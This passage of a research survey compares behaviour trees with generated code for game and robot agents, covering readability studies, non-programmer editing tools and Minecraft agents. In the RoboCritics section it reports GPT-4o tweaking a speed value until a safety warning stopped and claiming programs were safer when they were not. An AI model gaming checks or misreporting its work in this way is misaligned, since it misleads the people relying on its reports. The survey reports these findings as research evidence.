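These experiments compare structured answers with ordinary prose, but Python also has a strict syntax. A model that starts writing a program before working out what to do may have the same trouble as one that starts its JSON too early. Lee and colleagues also warn against applying their results to function calling, where the format affects more than the answer's appearance.

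### Comparisons of whole policies

Most of this evidence concerns single answers or short series of calls, but a behaviour tree or a control program has to work in situations that arise later, when the model may no longer be involved. Researchers could isolate the effect of the format by giving one model the same task, primitives, instructions and number of attempts, and changing only whether it writes a tree or a program.

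Ratnayake, Pritchard and colleagues (2026), in *A Generative Partially Specified Finite State Machine Approach to Complex Behaviour Planning*, compared two kinds of structured plan. Their system, Fabric, has a model write a state machine in XML, while BTGenBot has a model write a behaviour tree in XML. Both systems produced plans for five navigation tasks, some with places the robot couldn't reach. Three people judged the plans and tested them in simulation.

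GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 together produced successful plans 91% of the time for Fabric and 54% of the time for BTGenBot. Fabric's advantage came entirely from prompts without an example.

| Prompt | State machines that succeeded | Behaviour trees that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No example | 126 of 150 | 13 of 150 |
| One example | 145 of 149 | 150 of 150 |

One example was enough for the models to write a correct tree every time, so these tasks weren't too hard to express as behaviour trees. The systems also used different prompts. Fabric's prompt drew on descriptions of the robot's abilities and the permitted XML elements, and Ratnayake and colleagues partly credit this prompt for Fabric's success. The models may also have seen few behaviour trees in training.

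Fabric's plans can run actions in sequence, or try alternatives after a failure until one succeeds. Behaviour trees do much the same with sequence and selector nodes. With small local models, only 10% of the state machines and 13% of the trees succeeded. The study didn't test programs written by models, so we can't tell from it whether code would have done better than either format.

A second study includes both trees and code, but it varied something else. Juhasz and Pfister (2026), in *Does Research-Paper Context Improve LLM-Generated Quadruped Navigation?*, had Claude Opus 5 write controllers for a simulated four-legged robot. They wanted to know whether the controllers improved when the model had access to research papers. They tried three arrangements:

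- The model wrote new nodes for a behaviour tree built around an existing navigation program. The existing program reached the goal in 10 of 20 mazes, and none of the ten nodes in the main comparison improved on this.
- The model edited an existing navigation program that succeeded in 45% of 20 mazes. The edited versions averaged 17% to 20%, even when the model had no research material.
- The model wrote a complete program from scratch, for a robot that had to make four trips although a door closed halfway through. Seven of eight programs succeeded without a research paper, and two of eight succeeded with one.

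These results do not show that complete programs are the best format, because the programs written from scratch had a different task from the trees and the edited programs, and the seven successes came from a different simulator. The model also wrote the tree's nodes as code, so the trees were partly free-form code too. In one version, five of the ten nodes never ran, while the other five were in control for at least 87.6% of the ticks. That tree did little to combine behaviours, because whichever node was running had largely replaced the navigation program underneath.

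Juhasz and Pfister also ran the 16 complete programs in two simulators, one with realistic physics and one in which the robot moves exactly as commanded. Six of the programs succeeded in one simulator but failed in the other. In the simpler simulator, the programs written with the research paper did slightly better, with six successes against five. The result of a comparison between trees and programs could therefore also depend on the simulator.

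## How well people can read each format

When a controller works in one simulator and fails in another, someone has to read it to find out why. Supporters of behaviour trees often claim that trees are easy to read, and supporters of programs say the same about programs. For example, *From Explainability to Interpretability* (Eberhardinger, 2025) turns the behaviour of game-playing agents into programs so that developers can read and edit it.

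### What a reader may want to know

People use the word "interpretable" for at least three different things. Someone who reads the guard's eight-line tree may want to:

- predict what the guard will do, for example when it is badly hurt and the exit is locked;
- find a fault, such as the six cases in which a badly hurt guard goes back on patrol;
- know why the model wrote this plan, for example why it put retreating above shooting.

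A reader predicts what a plan will do by following it through one situation, and researchers call a policy simulatable if people can do this well. To find a fault, the reader also has to know what the guard is meant to do and think of a situation in which the plan does something else. Someone who could predict the plan's behavior correctly in every situation may still never think of the one in which it goes wrong.

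Reading a plan helps people predict what the agent will do and find faults, because the software executes the plan as written. If the tree checks `low_health` first, so does the guard. The same is true of a Python program. In either format, the reader also needs to know what the primitives do.

But the plan doesn't record why the model chose it. A model could write the guard's tree after weighing the guard's chances of survival, or by copying an example from the prompt. Constrained decoding can also change the choice, as when the mask turned attempts to write `reload` into `retreat`, and a reader can't tell from the plan whether that happened.

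A model writing Python can add comments, which may give reasons. The interpreter skips comments, so a false one doesn't affect the game and a test run won't expose it.

### Predicting what a car will do

Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, tested how well people could predict the actions of a simulated car on a three-lane highway. They recruited 231 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, and gave each person the car's policy in one of four formats:

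- a decision tree;
- if-else code with the same logic;
- a plain-text description of the tree;
- a simplified version of that text, with easier wording and indented lines.

Everyone first watched a one-minute video of the car. They then watched four eight-second clips, and after each one they chose the car's next actions from five options and rated their confidence. Next, they repeated the four predictions with the policy in front of them. Finally, they answered a survey about usability and trust.

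Tambwekar and colleagues scored the improvement like this:

score = Σ c₂ₙ δ₂ₙ − Σ c₁ₙ δ₁ₙ, summed over the four clips n

Here c is the reader's confidence, from 0.2 to 1, and δ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The subscript 1 marks predictions made without the policy, and 2 marks those made with it. Suppose a reader without the policy makes two right and two wrong predictions, all at confidence 0.6, for a total of 0. With the policy, the reader gets three right and one wrong, all at confidence 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The score is then 1.6, on a scale from −8 to 8.

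The table shows the main differences that were statistically significant. They come from a regression that also took the readers' backgrounds into account.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions with the policy, out of 4 | Tree 1.26 above simplified text and 1.14 above plain text |
| Improvement score | Tree 2.52 and code 1.41 above simplified text |
| Rated ease of use | Tree and both kinds of text above code |
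| Rated usefulness | Simplified text above tree and code |

Readers made better predictions with the tree than with text. Tambwekar and colleagues report no significant advantage of the tree over code, the comparison that matters most for choosing an agent's format. Code was clearly worse than the tree only in readers' ratings of ease of use.

Readers with little computing experience, by contrast, scored 2.16 points higher with the simplified text than with the tree, and 1.44 points higher with the simplified text than with code. One participant called the code "functionally useless" for the task, and another said that reading it made them doubt their initial choice and gave them no reassurance. So the best format for a programmer may be a poor one for a level designer who doesn't program.

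Readers as a whole rated the simplified text more useful than the tree, although they predicted better with the tree. Their attitude was also more favourable if the car reached the finish line in the first video than if it crashed, even though the policy was the same. Those who saw it finish didn't predict any better. These results are a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people whether they find a format readable.

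The experiment used very simple policies. People wrote the trees without a language model, on a form with at most 15 boxes in four levels. These were decision trees, which are easier to follow than behaviour trees. To read a behaviour tree, a person has to know, for example, that the guard will turn and shoot if `retreat` fails. The code was also easy to read because it consisted of if-else statements, without the loops and changing variables of a longer program.

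The tree and the code had the same logic and differed only in how they looked on the page. A developer might therefore get the same benefit by having software draw simple if-else code as a tree, without changing what the model writes.

### Finding faults in a set of rules

It's harder to check that an agent will always behave well than to predict one action. Siu, Leahy and Mann studied this kind of checking in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), using signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must be true at which times. A rule might require a robot to stay out of a certain area for the first 30 steps. The robot may do anything that obeys the rules.

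Siu and colleagues showed 62 adults sets of rules for a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to avoid the red players, who didn't move, and bring a flag back home. For each of 30 sets of rules, participants had to decide whether:

- every plan that obeyed the rules would win;
- some plan that obeyed the rules could lose;
- no plan could obey the rules at all.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the sets of rules were valid, meaning that every permitted plan would win, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have been right about 50% of the time.

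Participants read some rules presented as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. Unfamiliar symbols alone therefore don't explain the difficulty they had with the rules.

Participants were much better at recognising valid rules than at noticing that a team could obey the rules and still lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, were often very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong. Familiarity with these methods correlated only weakly with higher scores.

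Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to help readers by making them work through examples. Some participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed a set of rules before calling it valid, or one losing path that obeyed it before calling it invalid. Average accuracy across the whole experiment was 65%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. People who drew paths took about twice as long as people who only read the rules, but were not significantly more accurate. When the software gave no feedback, 34% of the paths they drew broke the rules.

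These figures don't measure how accurately people would check a behaviour tree or a Python program. Temporal-logic rules allow many behaviours, while the guard's tree or program specifies one action in each situation, which should make it easier to check. But someone reading a plan can still make the same mistake of approving it after imagining a few situations in which it works. For example, the guard's tree looks sensible to anyone who pictures only a healthy guard, or a wounded one with a clear way out.

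One of Hurley and colleagues' participants usefully imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A designer could read the guard's tree the same way, asking how the guard could get itself killed without breaking any rule in the tree, and would soon think of the locked door. For a small tree without memory, software can also list all 32 cases, so the designer doesn't have to think of them. Such a list may help more than a more readable layout.

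Siu and colleagues suggest showing readers examples of what the rules allow, or asking them to pick the valid set of rules from several instead of approving or rejecting one. They also looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable. None had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

### What robot developers report

Most of the evidence on behaviour trees themselves comes from asking people about them. Ghzouli, Horkoff and colleagues (2026) spent three months helping a team at a car-industry company adopt behaviour trees. They then surveyed 34 people who had used behaviour trees in robotics, about two thirds of them in industry. Their manuscript, *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems*, is still under review.

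The team had previously used state machines. One member found the trees easier to understand but harder to start programming with. The team also found that the tree made it easier to discuss a task and to notice requirements early, such as those of the robot's operator or a safety expert.

In the survey, 72% of those who answered the question said behaviour trees had made it easier to understand what a robot does and how it decides. Five people (17%) saw no clear effect, and three (10%) said understanding had become worse. The complaints were about how trees compare with state machines and about introducing trees to people who didn't know them. Some supporters also said it took time to learn how ticks work. One wrote that "it takes a while to rewire your brain" and that large trees could be intimidating.

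Opinions on communication were more divided. Of those who answered, 57% said trees had improved it and 43% saw no difference. One respondent said less technical colleagues liked the diagrams. Another found trees helped in conversations with other developers but made no difference with less technical people.

Ghzouli and colleagues' survey results probably favour behaviour trees, because they surveyed only people who had used them, and people who dislike a tool often stop using it. The survey also asked for opinions and didn't test whether anyone could predict a robot's actions. When respondents compared trees with something else, it was usually a state machine, so the survey provides little evidence about whether a tree is easier to read than code.

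Behavior trees showed less of an advantage in a controlled experiment. In *Effects of specifying robotic missions in behavior trees and state machines*, Dragule, Bainomugisha and colleagues (2025) had end users specify robot tasks in both formats. Participants rated both formats above the middle of a five-point scale for comprehension, with a negligible difference between them, and rated state machines slightly higher for usability. Dragule and colleagues concluded that end users need basic training in both.

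None of these studies gave the same readers a behaviour tree and a program to compare. Tambwekar and colleagues came closest, using decision trees and if-else code.

### How much detail to put in the tree

The size of a tree depends partly on how much its author puts into each action. Ghzouli and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves to a pick-up point. The tree can have a single `Move` node, or separate nodes for looking up the location, planning a path and driving there. In their survey, 84% of respondents found it hard to choose the right level of detail.

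When Ghzouli and colleagues asked whether too much detail made trees harder to change and maintain, 43% of respondents agreed and 43% disagreed. Some complained that small steps broke the plan into fragments and made it harder to follow. Others used more detail when it let them reuse parts of a tree.

A longer tree can make it easier to find out what went wrong. Suppose a designer replaces the guard's `retreat` with four actions that choose an exit, plan a route, open the door and run. A reader can now see that a locked door will stop the guard at the third action, whereas the original tree shows only that `retreat` may fail. The shorter tree still makes it easier to see what the guard does first when it is hurt.

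Software can help people follow a large tree while it runs. Iovino and colleagues mention tools that highlight the behaviour a robot is executing and show its return status. These tools help a supervisor understand what the robot is doing now, but someone who wants to know what it will do in a new situation still has to read the tree.

Experiments provide little evidence about how readability changes with size. Siu and colleagues used sets of rules with 17 to 49 symbols, and Hurley and colleagues used 43 to 97. Neither team found that length significantly affected accuracy, but accuracy was already poor for short rules. The largest possible tree in Tambwekar and colleagues' study had 15 nodes, compared with 77 in the robot tree mentioned earlier.

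### Using language models as test readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, proposed using language models as readers. Their measure, called LINT, works as follows:

1. One model receives a program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in ordinary words.
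2. Another model checks that the explanation doesn't contain programming jargon. If it does, the first model writes a new one.
3. A third model receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and tries to write the program again.
4. Software compares the behaviour of the original program with that of the reconstruction.

If E(π) is the explanation of program π, R(E(π)) is the program reconstructed from it, and B measures how similarly two programs behave, the score for n programs is

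LINT = (1/n) Σ B(π, R(E(π)))

For each explanation, the third model makes five attempts and only the best one counts.

Bashir and colleagues used GPT-4 for all three roles. They first tried ten ordinary C programs, for tasks such as sorting and playing noughts and crosses, together with competition versions that programmers had deliberately made hard to read. GPT-4 reconstructed every ordinary program and none of the hard-to-read ones.

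Bashir and colleagues then used programs that play MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which players collect resources, build structures and train units to fight. A search algorithm wrote 20 of these in a small domain-specific language, and people wrote another ten in Java. The researchers made them harder to read by adding lines that had no effect on the game.

| Useless lines added | Same action, DSL programs | Same match result, DSL programs | Same action, Java programs | Same match result, Java programs |
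|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5% | 84% | 98% | 95% |
| Some | 86.6% | 70.5% | 92% | 84% |
| More | 73.2% | 49% | 85% | 80% |

The scores fell as the programs became more cluttered, as they should if LINT measures readability. With the most clutter, the reconstructed DSL programs were about as similar to the originals as a program picked at random from the same set, which chose the same action as the original 73.3% of the time. The match rates are high partly because so many moves in MicroRTS are workers collecting resources, whatever the player's strategy.

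We can't tell from the table whether the small language or Java is easier to read. The two sets contained different strategies by different authors, and Bashir and colleagues added different numbers of useless lines to them. GPT-4's training data also probably contained far more Java than code in the small language.

Bashir and colleagues did not compare LINT scores with how well people understood the programs. They assumed that useless lines make a program harder for people to read. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that LINT would correctly rank two cleanly written formats. A language model may know more about strategy games than a new player does, or less about an unusual DSL than its designers do. Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the best test.

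### Asking a model to explain the program

If a language model can explain any program in plain words, people may have little need to read the program itself. Readers with little computing experience predicted the car's actions best from simplified text, which gives this idea some support. But people wrote the original descriptions in that experiment, and Tambwekar and colleagues kept only those that accurately described their trees.

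A model's explanation of a program is a separate output and may not match the program. In one example from Bashir and colleagues, the original MicroRTS program had the instruction to train workers in an inner loop, which gave it priority over everything else that used resources. GPT-4's explanation mentioned the workers first but omitted their priority. In the reconstructed program, the instruction was in the main loop, so other units could use up the resources before the player trained any workers.

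The two programs behaved identically in the test despite the missing rule. Early in the game, when the player trains workers, it doesn't have enough resources to build a barracks, which it needs to train the stronger units. If a match started with a barracks and more resources, the two programs could behave differently, and someone who had read only the explanation wouldn't expect the difference.

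GPT-4 also wrote that the program's overall goal was a robust base and an aggressive stance towards the opponent. This was GPT-4's interpretation, since a search algorithm had produced the program by having programs play against each other. The interpretation may help people think about the program, but it doesn't explain why the program exists.

The same problem arises when someone asks a model about a plan it wrote itself. Suppose a mask turned `reload` into `retreat`, and the designer later asks why the guard retreats. The model can read the finished plan, but the plan doesn't show that the mask changed the word. The model may answer that a wounded guard should protect itself, which sounds reasonable but isn't why the plan says `retreat`.

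A developer can avoid some of these errors by explaining a structured plan with an ordinary program instead of a language model. Tambwekar and colleagues' system turns a decision tree into text with fixed templates, so the wording follows directly from the tree. A similar program could begin its description of the guard's tree with "If health is low, retreat. If health is not low or the retreat fails, check for an enemy." This is practical because the format has only a few kinds of node. Unrestricted Python has many more constructs, and a line-by-line translation of a long program would probably be as hard to follow as the code.

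Even with an accurate translation, readers still have to find the faults themselves. Siu and colleagues translated the formulas directly into English, and people judged the rules no more accurately with the English text than with the formulas.

A designer can test an explanation by turning it into predictions. If a model writes that a badly hurt guard always runs away, the designer can lock the exit, put an enemy in view and run the game. The behaviour tree will make the guard turn and shoot, so the explanation is wrong. But running the game can't test the model's explanation of why it put retreating first.

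## Changing an agent's behaviour without programming

Suppose a level designer who has never programmed finds the guard too timid. The designer types "make the guard braver", and a language model moves the `enemy_visible` branch of the tree above the `low_health` branch. The guard now fights to the death, but the designer only wanted it to fight a little longer before running away.

To get the guard right, the designer has to:

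- say what the guard should do;
- check what the model wrote;
- correct it, by editing it or by asking again;
- decide what to do if the corrections don't work.

Anyone can describe a guard in ordinary words, whether the model then writes a tree or a Python program. The format could matter more in the other three steps. However, each study below used only one format, so they don't directly show which is easier for a non-programmer to change.

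### Describing the behaviour

Language models are good at turning a plain request into a formal goal. In *Automatic Behavior Tree Expansion with LLMs for Robotic Manipulation*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 requests from a set of 100 café tasks and had it write each one as goal conditions for a planner. GPT-4 was right on all the easy and medium requests and on 97% of the hard ones.

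They first had to improve the prompt. One of its original examples used "turn up the air conditioning" to mean a higher temperature, while most people who say this want the room cooler. With that example in the prompt, GPT-4 gave the opposite of the right answer to every request about the air conditioning's temperature.

People also differ in how well they describe a program. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, had 100 students build small web applications by describing them to a model, without seeing the code. Students who did better on a computer science test tended to build better applications (a correlation of 0.39), as did better writers (0.29). The link with computer science remained after the researchers controlled for general reasoning ability. Knowing how programs work therefore seems to help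 even when the user doesn't see the code.

### A tree editor with an assistant

In *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees*, Styrud, Iovino and colleagues (2026) studied people editing behaviour trees for a simulated robot. In their drag-and-drop editor, BETR-GUI, the user first sets a goal by typing it for GPT-4 to translate or by dragging conditions into place. The editor draws the goal so the user can check it. An assistant then suggests a tree, which the user can load, change and run in the simulator. During a run, each node's border turns green for success, red for failure or yellow for running.

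The assistant combines four methods:

- A planner works backwards from the goal. To get a cube into a bowl, it adds the action that places the cube there, and then whatever has to be true first, such as the robot holding the cube.
- If the planner gets stuck, GPT-4 suggests a condition that the planner's information left out.
- Genetic programming changes and recombines trees at random and keeps those that score well in the simulator.
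- Bayesian optimisation adjusts numbers, such as positions, using as few trial runs as possible.

Sixty people had 15 minutes for each of three tasks: stacking cubes, laying a table and sorting rubbish. Everyone did one task with the full assistant, one with no assistant, and one with a version that lacked one of the four methods. Beforehand they watched a five-minute video and practised for five minutes.

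The software scored each tree on how close the objects ended up to their goals, with deductions for large trees, failed actions and long movements. A two-node tree that does nothing scores 0, and 100 is the best score any participant reached.

| Version | Average score | Usability rating, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full assistant | 91.1 | 69.2 |
| No Bayesian optimisation | 90.4 | 75.2 |
| No genetic programming | 82.0 | 69.3 |
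| No planner | 43.4 | 51.5 |
| No GPT-4 | 39.9 | 51.8 |
| No assistant | 30.2 | 59.3 |
| Full assistant, with nobody editing the tree | 88.1 | Not applicable |

People did far better with the full assistant than without one. Most of the benefit depended on having both GPT-4 and the planner. When either was removed, the assistant's first suggestion didn't complete any part of the task, and people didn't score significantly better than with no assistant. Removing either of the other two methods made no significant difference.

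To find out what people added, Styrud and colleagues also ran the assistant alone, five times per participant, with the goal that participant had set and the time they had left. People working with the assistant scored about three points more than the assistant alone, a small but statistically significant gain. A person had set the goal in both cases, so the gain reflects only the later steps. The score also rewards small trees and short movements, so part of the gain may come from tidier trees rather than better results.

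The participants were mostly engineering or computer science students and professional software developers. On a five-point scale, their average familiarity was 3.87 for programming and 2.13 for behaviour trees. The study therefore provides good evidence that this assistant helps programmers who are new to behaviour trees, but little evidence about people who have never programmed.

Even these participants had trouble with the format. One wrote that it "took me a while to get the fallback nodes", the selectors in the guard's tree. Participants who knew behaviour trees better scored higher. A complete novice might gain even more from the assistant, or might be less able to spot a bad suggestion.

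Some people had the opposite problem and rejected good suggestions. They declined to load a tree that already solved the task because they thought they could do better, and then failed to find any solution. One participant explained that "when AI gives a bad advice, you don't trust it again."

### Editing a plan by hand

Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *SHRIMP*, tested a simpler kind of structured plan on people with limited experience of robots. GPT-5.1 turned a typed request into a sequence of blocks for a robot with two arms, and the user could try the sequence in a simulator before running it on the real robot. Each of the 35 participants did the same kitchen task with three versions of the software:

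- In one, they could see the plan, reorder or add blocks, and change values such as the position of a cup.
- In another, they could see the main steps but could change them only by typing a new request.
- In the third, they couldn't see the plan at all.

When people could see and edit the plan, they felt more in control than when they saw no plan (3.50 against 3.15 on the researchers' scale) and found the robot's behaviour more transparent (4.77 against 4.34). Seeing the main steps without being able to edit them made no significant difference to either rating.

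But people were no more successful at the task with the editable plan. They also found it more work than the version that showed only the main steps, with an average workload of 37.9 against 29.9. This difference was significant only for the easiest task, clearing the table, in which the robot often already had the right positions.

Some corrections are easier to make by hand than in words. One participant said it was much easier to enter a value for where an object should go than to describe the place. Asking the model again can also change parts of the plan that were already right. Six participants noticed that similar requests produced different plans, sometimes with the steps reordered so that the robot could not reach its target.

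If the guard's tree contained a number for how much health counts as low, the level designer could change that number without changing anything else. The same is true of a number in a Python program, if the designer can find it and knows what it does.

*Robo-Blocks* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the model a smaller role. The user and the model first write a story about what the robot does. The model then turns the story into goals, such as greeting somebody, and gives hints about which blocks to use, but the user assembles the program. The researchers chose this design because they worry that people who receive finished programs come to rely on the model and don't learn to program.

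### Reading code in plain language

A non-programmer can't check Python by reading it, but software can explain the code to them. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents such a system for spreadsheets. The user asks for a calculation, and a model writes Python that the user never sees. Other software translates the code into short steps in plain English. The user can edit those steps and send them back as a new request.

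In one task, participants had to count how often New Orleans had won the Super Bowl, the American football championship. The model sometimes counted the games New Orleans had hosted instead. The English version began with a step that selected rows by "Host City". One participant saw the mistake immediately and redirected the model to the column of winners.

Liu and colleagues compared this system with one that gave only general advice on writing requests, such as breaking the task into steps. Twelve people used each system. All 24 completed all three tasks, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they took or how many requests they made.

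The groups differed in how they recovered from mistakes. People who could read the steps recognised more often that an answer was partly right and built on it. They moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 times in the other group.

Only three of the 24 participants had little or no programming experience, and 14 had at least a moderate amount. The tables had only 20 to 30 rows, so people could check many answers by eye.

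Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who fit the description better. They worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. The model Llama 3.1 70B wrote and ran code for eight analyses of a television company's sales. The participants read explanations of the analyses and listed any shortcomings.

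The researchers made the task easier than it would be at work. They corrected the explanations by hand to match the code, warned people on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for the best answers. Even so, people found none of the faults reliably, and everyone missed some of the faults that could have led to a bad business decision.

One question was how much sales would rise at the best price between $800 and $1,200. The program tested only $1,000. Only five of the ten people noticed this, though doing so takes no technical knowledge. People were also better at noticing something wrong than something missing. For instance, most didn't notice that an analysis of sudden peaks in sales had ignored holidays.

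In a second survey, 18 people read explanations that were divided into clear steps. Eight of the nine who saw the pricing analysis in this form noticed that it had tested only one price. When the researchers added two alternative methods to each step, only four of nine noticed. These groups are too small to show how well such changes work in general, but the first result suggests that listing the steps can help a reader find a simple fault, even if the plan itself is written in Python.

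Several participants wanted to see graphs and concrete results instead of statistical terms. A level designer has an advantage here because anyone can watch how a guard behaves. But watching shows only the situations that come up, so the designer still has to think of others, such as a locked door.

### When the correction fails

Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 162 vibe coders, who build software by describing it to a model and judge the result mainly by running it. A third had no programming training, a third were novices and a third were professionals.

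The three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality, and all knew that it could look right and still be wrong. But people without training were more likely than professionals to ask the model again instead of finding the fault themselves, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. About 45% of professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who never did.

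These results are self-reported. The differences between the groups also disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how much code people wrote without AI and how long they had used the tools. People who wrote more code themselves checked the model's code more often, which suggests that practice matters more than being a professional.

Fawzy and colleagues point out that asking the model again may be the efficient choice. This works as long as the model can fix the problem. When it can't, a person who doesn't understand the code has little else to try. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) cites a study of livestreamed coding sessions in which a user pasted 31 error messages in a row into the model.

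*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman with no software background who produced a working application without an expert's help. She wrote a specification in Romanian, had Google's model build the application, and tested and corrected it herself. The model made significant mistakes along the way. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often non-programmers succeed.

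A structured plan can make it easier to see where a run stopped. In BETR-GUI, a blocked `retreat` would turn red, so a designer could see which step had failed without having to understand an error message. If the fault is inside `retreat`, the designer may still be unable to fix it.

### Who writes the primitives

This limit blocks the level designer's original request. Making the guard hold out longer requires lowering the health threshold, which is set inside the `low_health` primitive. Neither the designer nor a model restricted to the five names can change it. If a programmer had written a `health_below` condition that takes a percentage, the designer could have changed 30 to 15.

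The structured plans in these studies all depended on such choices. Schroder and colleagues wrote nine primitives for their robot, including `grasp`, `pour` and `wait`. BETR-GUI offers five conditions and five actions. In Styrud and colleagues' 2024 system, people also wrote down what must be true before each skill can run and what the skill changes, since the planner needs both.

A model can fill some gaps in that information. In one test, the robot couldn't pick up a blue cube because a red one was on top of it. GPT-4 suggested a new condition, that nothing may be on the blue cube, and the planner added the steps to remove the red one. GPT-4 found the missing conditions ten times out of ten in all ten situations tested. This worked because the robot already had the skills to move a cube. When no skill fits, a new condition can't help, and a model may substitute something else without saying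 so, like the robot that was asked to call a lift and instead drove somewhere and waited.

Code that can only call functions from a given library has the same limit. In *RoboCritics*, Kim, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write programs for a robot arm using a list of ready-made functions. When a check warned that the arm was moving too fast, the model kept changing the number in `reduce_speed` until the warning stopped, rather than looking for a different way to move. Kim and colleagues think a larger library would allow better corrections.

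People can also divide the work the other way round. *Persona-Based Process Design for Assistive Human-Robot Workplaces for Persons with Disabilities* (2026) suggests that a robotics expert could design the whole behaviour tree, while non-experts create and maintain the individual actions in a simple visual language. The non-experts would then control how the robot picks something up, but the expert would still decide the order of its work.

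### Letting the model write what is missing

Capable coding models may remove this bottleneck. If the guard has no `health_below` condition, the model can write one in a few lines, so the designer doesn't have to wait for a programmer. Styrud and colleagues mention later research on robots in which a model adds missing skill templates as well as missing conditions. Most of the studies above also used models that newer ones have overtaken, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, and a better model makes fewer mistakes that a non-programmer could miss.

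But the new primitive is free-form code, so checking its name against the list isn't enough. Suppose the designer wants a wounded guard to call for help before running away, and the model writes a new action for this:

```
sequence:
    condition: low_health
    action: call_for_help
    action: retreat
```

The designer tests the tree on a level with several guards, and it works. The model has written `call_for_help` so that it returns `running` until another guard answers. On a level with only one guard, nobody answers, so the sequence never reaches `retreat` and the guard stands still until it dies. The tree looks correct, and a designer who can't read the code has no way of knowing this could happen.

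Before adding the action to the list, someone should therefore test when it returns success, failure and running, including in situations where it can't be completed. They should also limit what its code can access, for example with a sandbox. A model can write the tests too, but someone still has to judge whether they cover the situations that matter.

Programmers can write some checks in advance for other people to use. Kim and colleagues wrote five for their robot arm, which look for collisions, high speeds, excessive use of space, dangerous positions of the gripper and places where the arm could trap a hand. The checks examine the arm's movement in a simulation, not the text of the program. If one finds a problem, the user can press a button to send the model an explanation and get a corrected program.

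Eighteen people, aged 19 to 68, used the system for three tasks, half with the checks and half without. The scores are out of 10.

| Task | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| Recycling | 6.78 | 5.56 |
| Sorting | 6.67 | 5.44 |
| Preparing breakfast | 5.56 | 3.89, possibly chance |

The scores came from the same five checks, so people who had the checks could see what would lose them points. The scores measure how safely and efficiently the robot moved, not whether it finished the task. One participant complained that a correction had left the arm stuck avoiding an object it could have moved over.

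Kim and colleagues also tried putting the rules in the prompt and asking GPT-4o to review its own program. These programs averaged 6.3 over the same three tasks, compared with 7.7 when the checks examined the movement. The model often wrote that it had made the program safer even though the arm still moved too fast or hit something. Neither method reliably removed the places where the arm could trap a hand.

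The correction button also let people skip the checking. One participant admitted that they didn't really analyse the changes and pressed the buttons again whenever a correction didn't work.

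## How game-playing agents use each format

Researchers can let a language model write a game character's whole policy and see how it plays, because a bad policy usually just makes the character lose, whereas a badly programmed robot can hurt somebody. They started with code and later also tried behaviour trees.

### Code for Minecraft characters

In Minecraft, players dig up materials and turn them into tools and buildings. Volum, Rao and colleagues (2022), in *Craft an Iron Sword*, connected a Minecraft character to Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code. Their prompt listed sample player commands, each followed by JavaScript that carried it out. When a player typed a new command, the software added it to the end of the list, Codex wrote the code for it, and the game ran that code.

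The code used Mineflayer, an open-source library for controlling Minecraft characters. Many of its functions were too detailed to match an everyday command, so Volum and colleagues wrote simpler ones around them, such as `openChest`. These were the character's primitives, but nothing restricted the model to them. When one player typed "go cut down an oak log", the model called `cutTree`, which didn't exist, and the program failed, although "Mine the tree" worked.

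Eight people who had played Minecraft tried the character for an hour each. In one task, the player was stuck in a cobweb and needed the character to make an iron sword from materials in a chest. Seven escaped, in an average of 4 minutes and 40 seconds. The character couldn't see the game, so it failed on commands such as "stand on that purple tile".

The prompt could hold only 2,048 tokens. When a conversation grew longer than that, the software went back to the original prompt, and the model lost any useful code it had written earlier.

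Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, saved such code for reuse. Their agent, also called Voyager, had no fixed goal except to discover as many different things in Minecraft as possible. It used GPT-4 in a loop:

1. GPT-4 receives the character's inventory, surroundings, health and past tasks, and proposes a next task that isn't too hard.
2. The software looks through a library of saved programs, called skills, and adds the five most relevant ones to the prompt.
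3. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function, which can call those skills as well as the basic Mineflayer functions.
4. The game runs the function and returns its messages, such as "I need 2 more planks", along with any error.
5. A second copy of GPT-4 judges whether the character has completed the task and, if not, suggests what to change.
6. If the task is complete, the software saves the function in the library. If not, GPT-4 tries again, and after four failed rounds it moves on to another task.

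In one case, GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe from acacia planks. The error message showed that Minecraft has no such item. In the next version, GPT-4 used the same planks to craft a wooden axe.

The model could extend its own list of primitives by saving functions to the library. Once it had saved a function that crafts a stone shovel, a later program could call that function by name.

Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three earlier agents. The table shows how many rounds of prompting each agent needed, on average, to make its first tool of each material. Each agent had three runs of up to 160 rounds.

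| Agent | Wood | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102, in one run of three |
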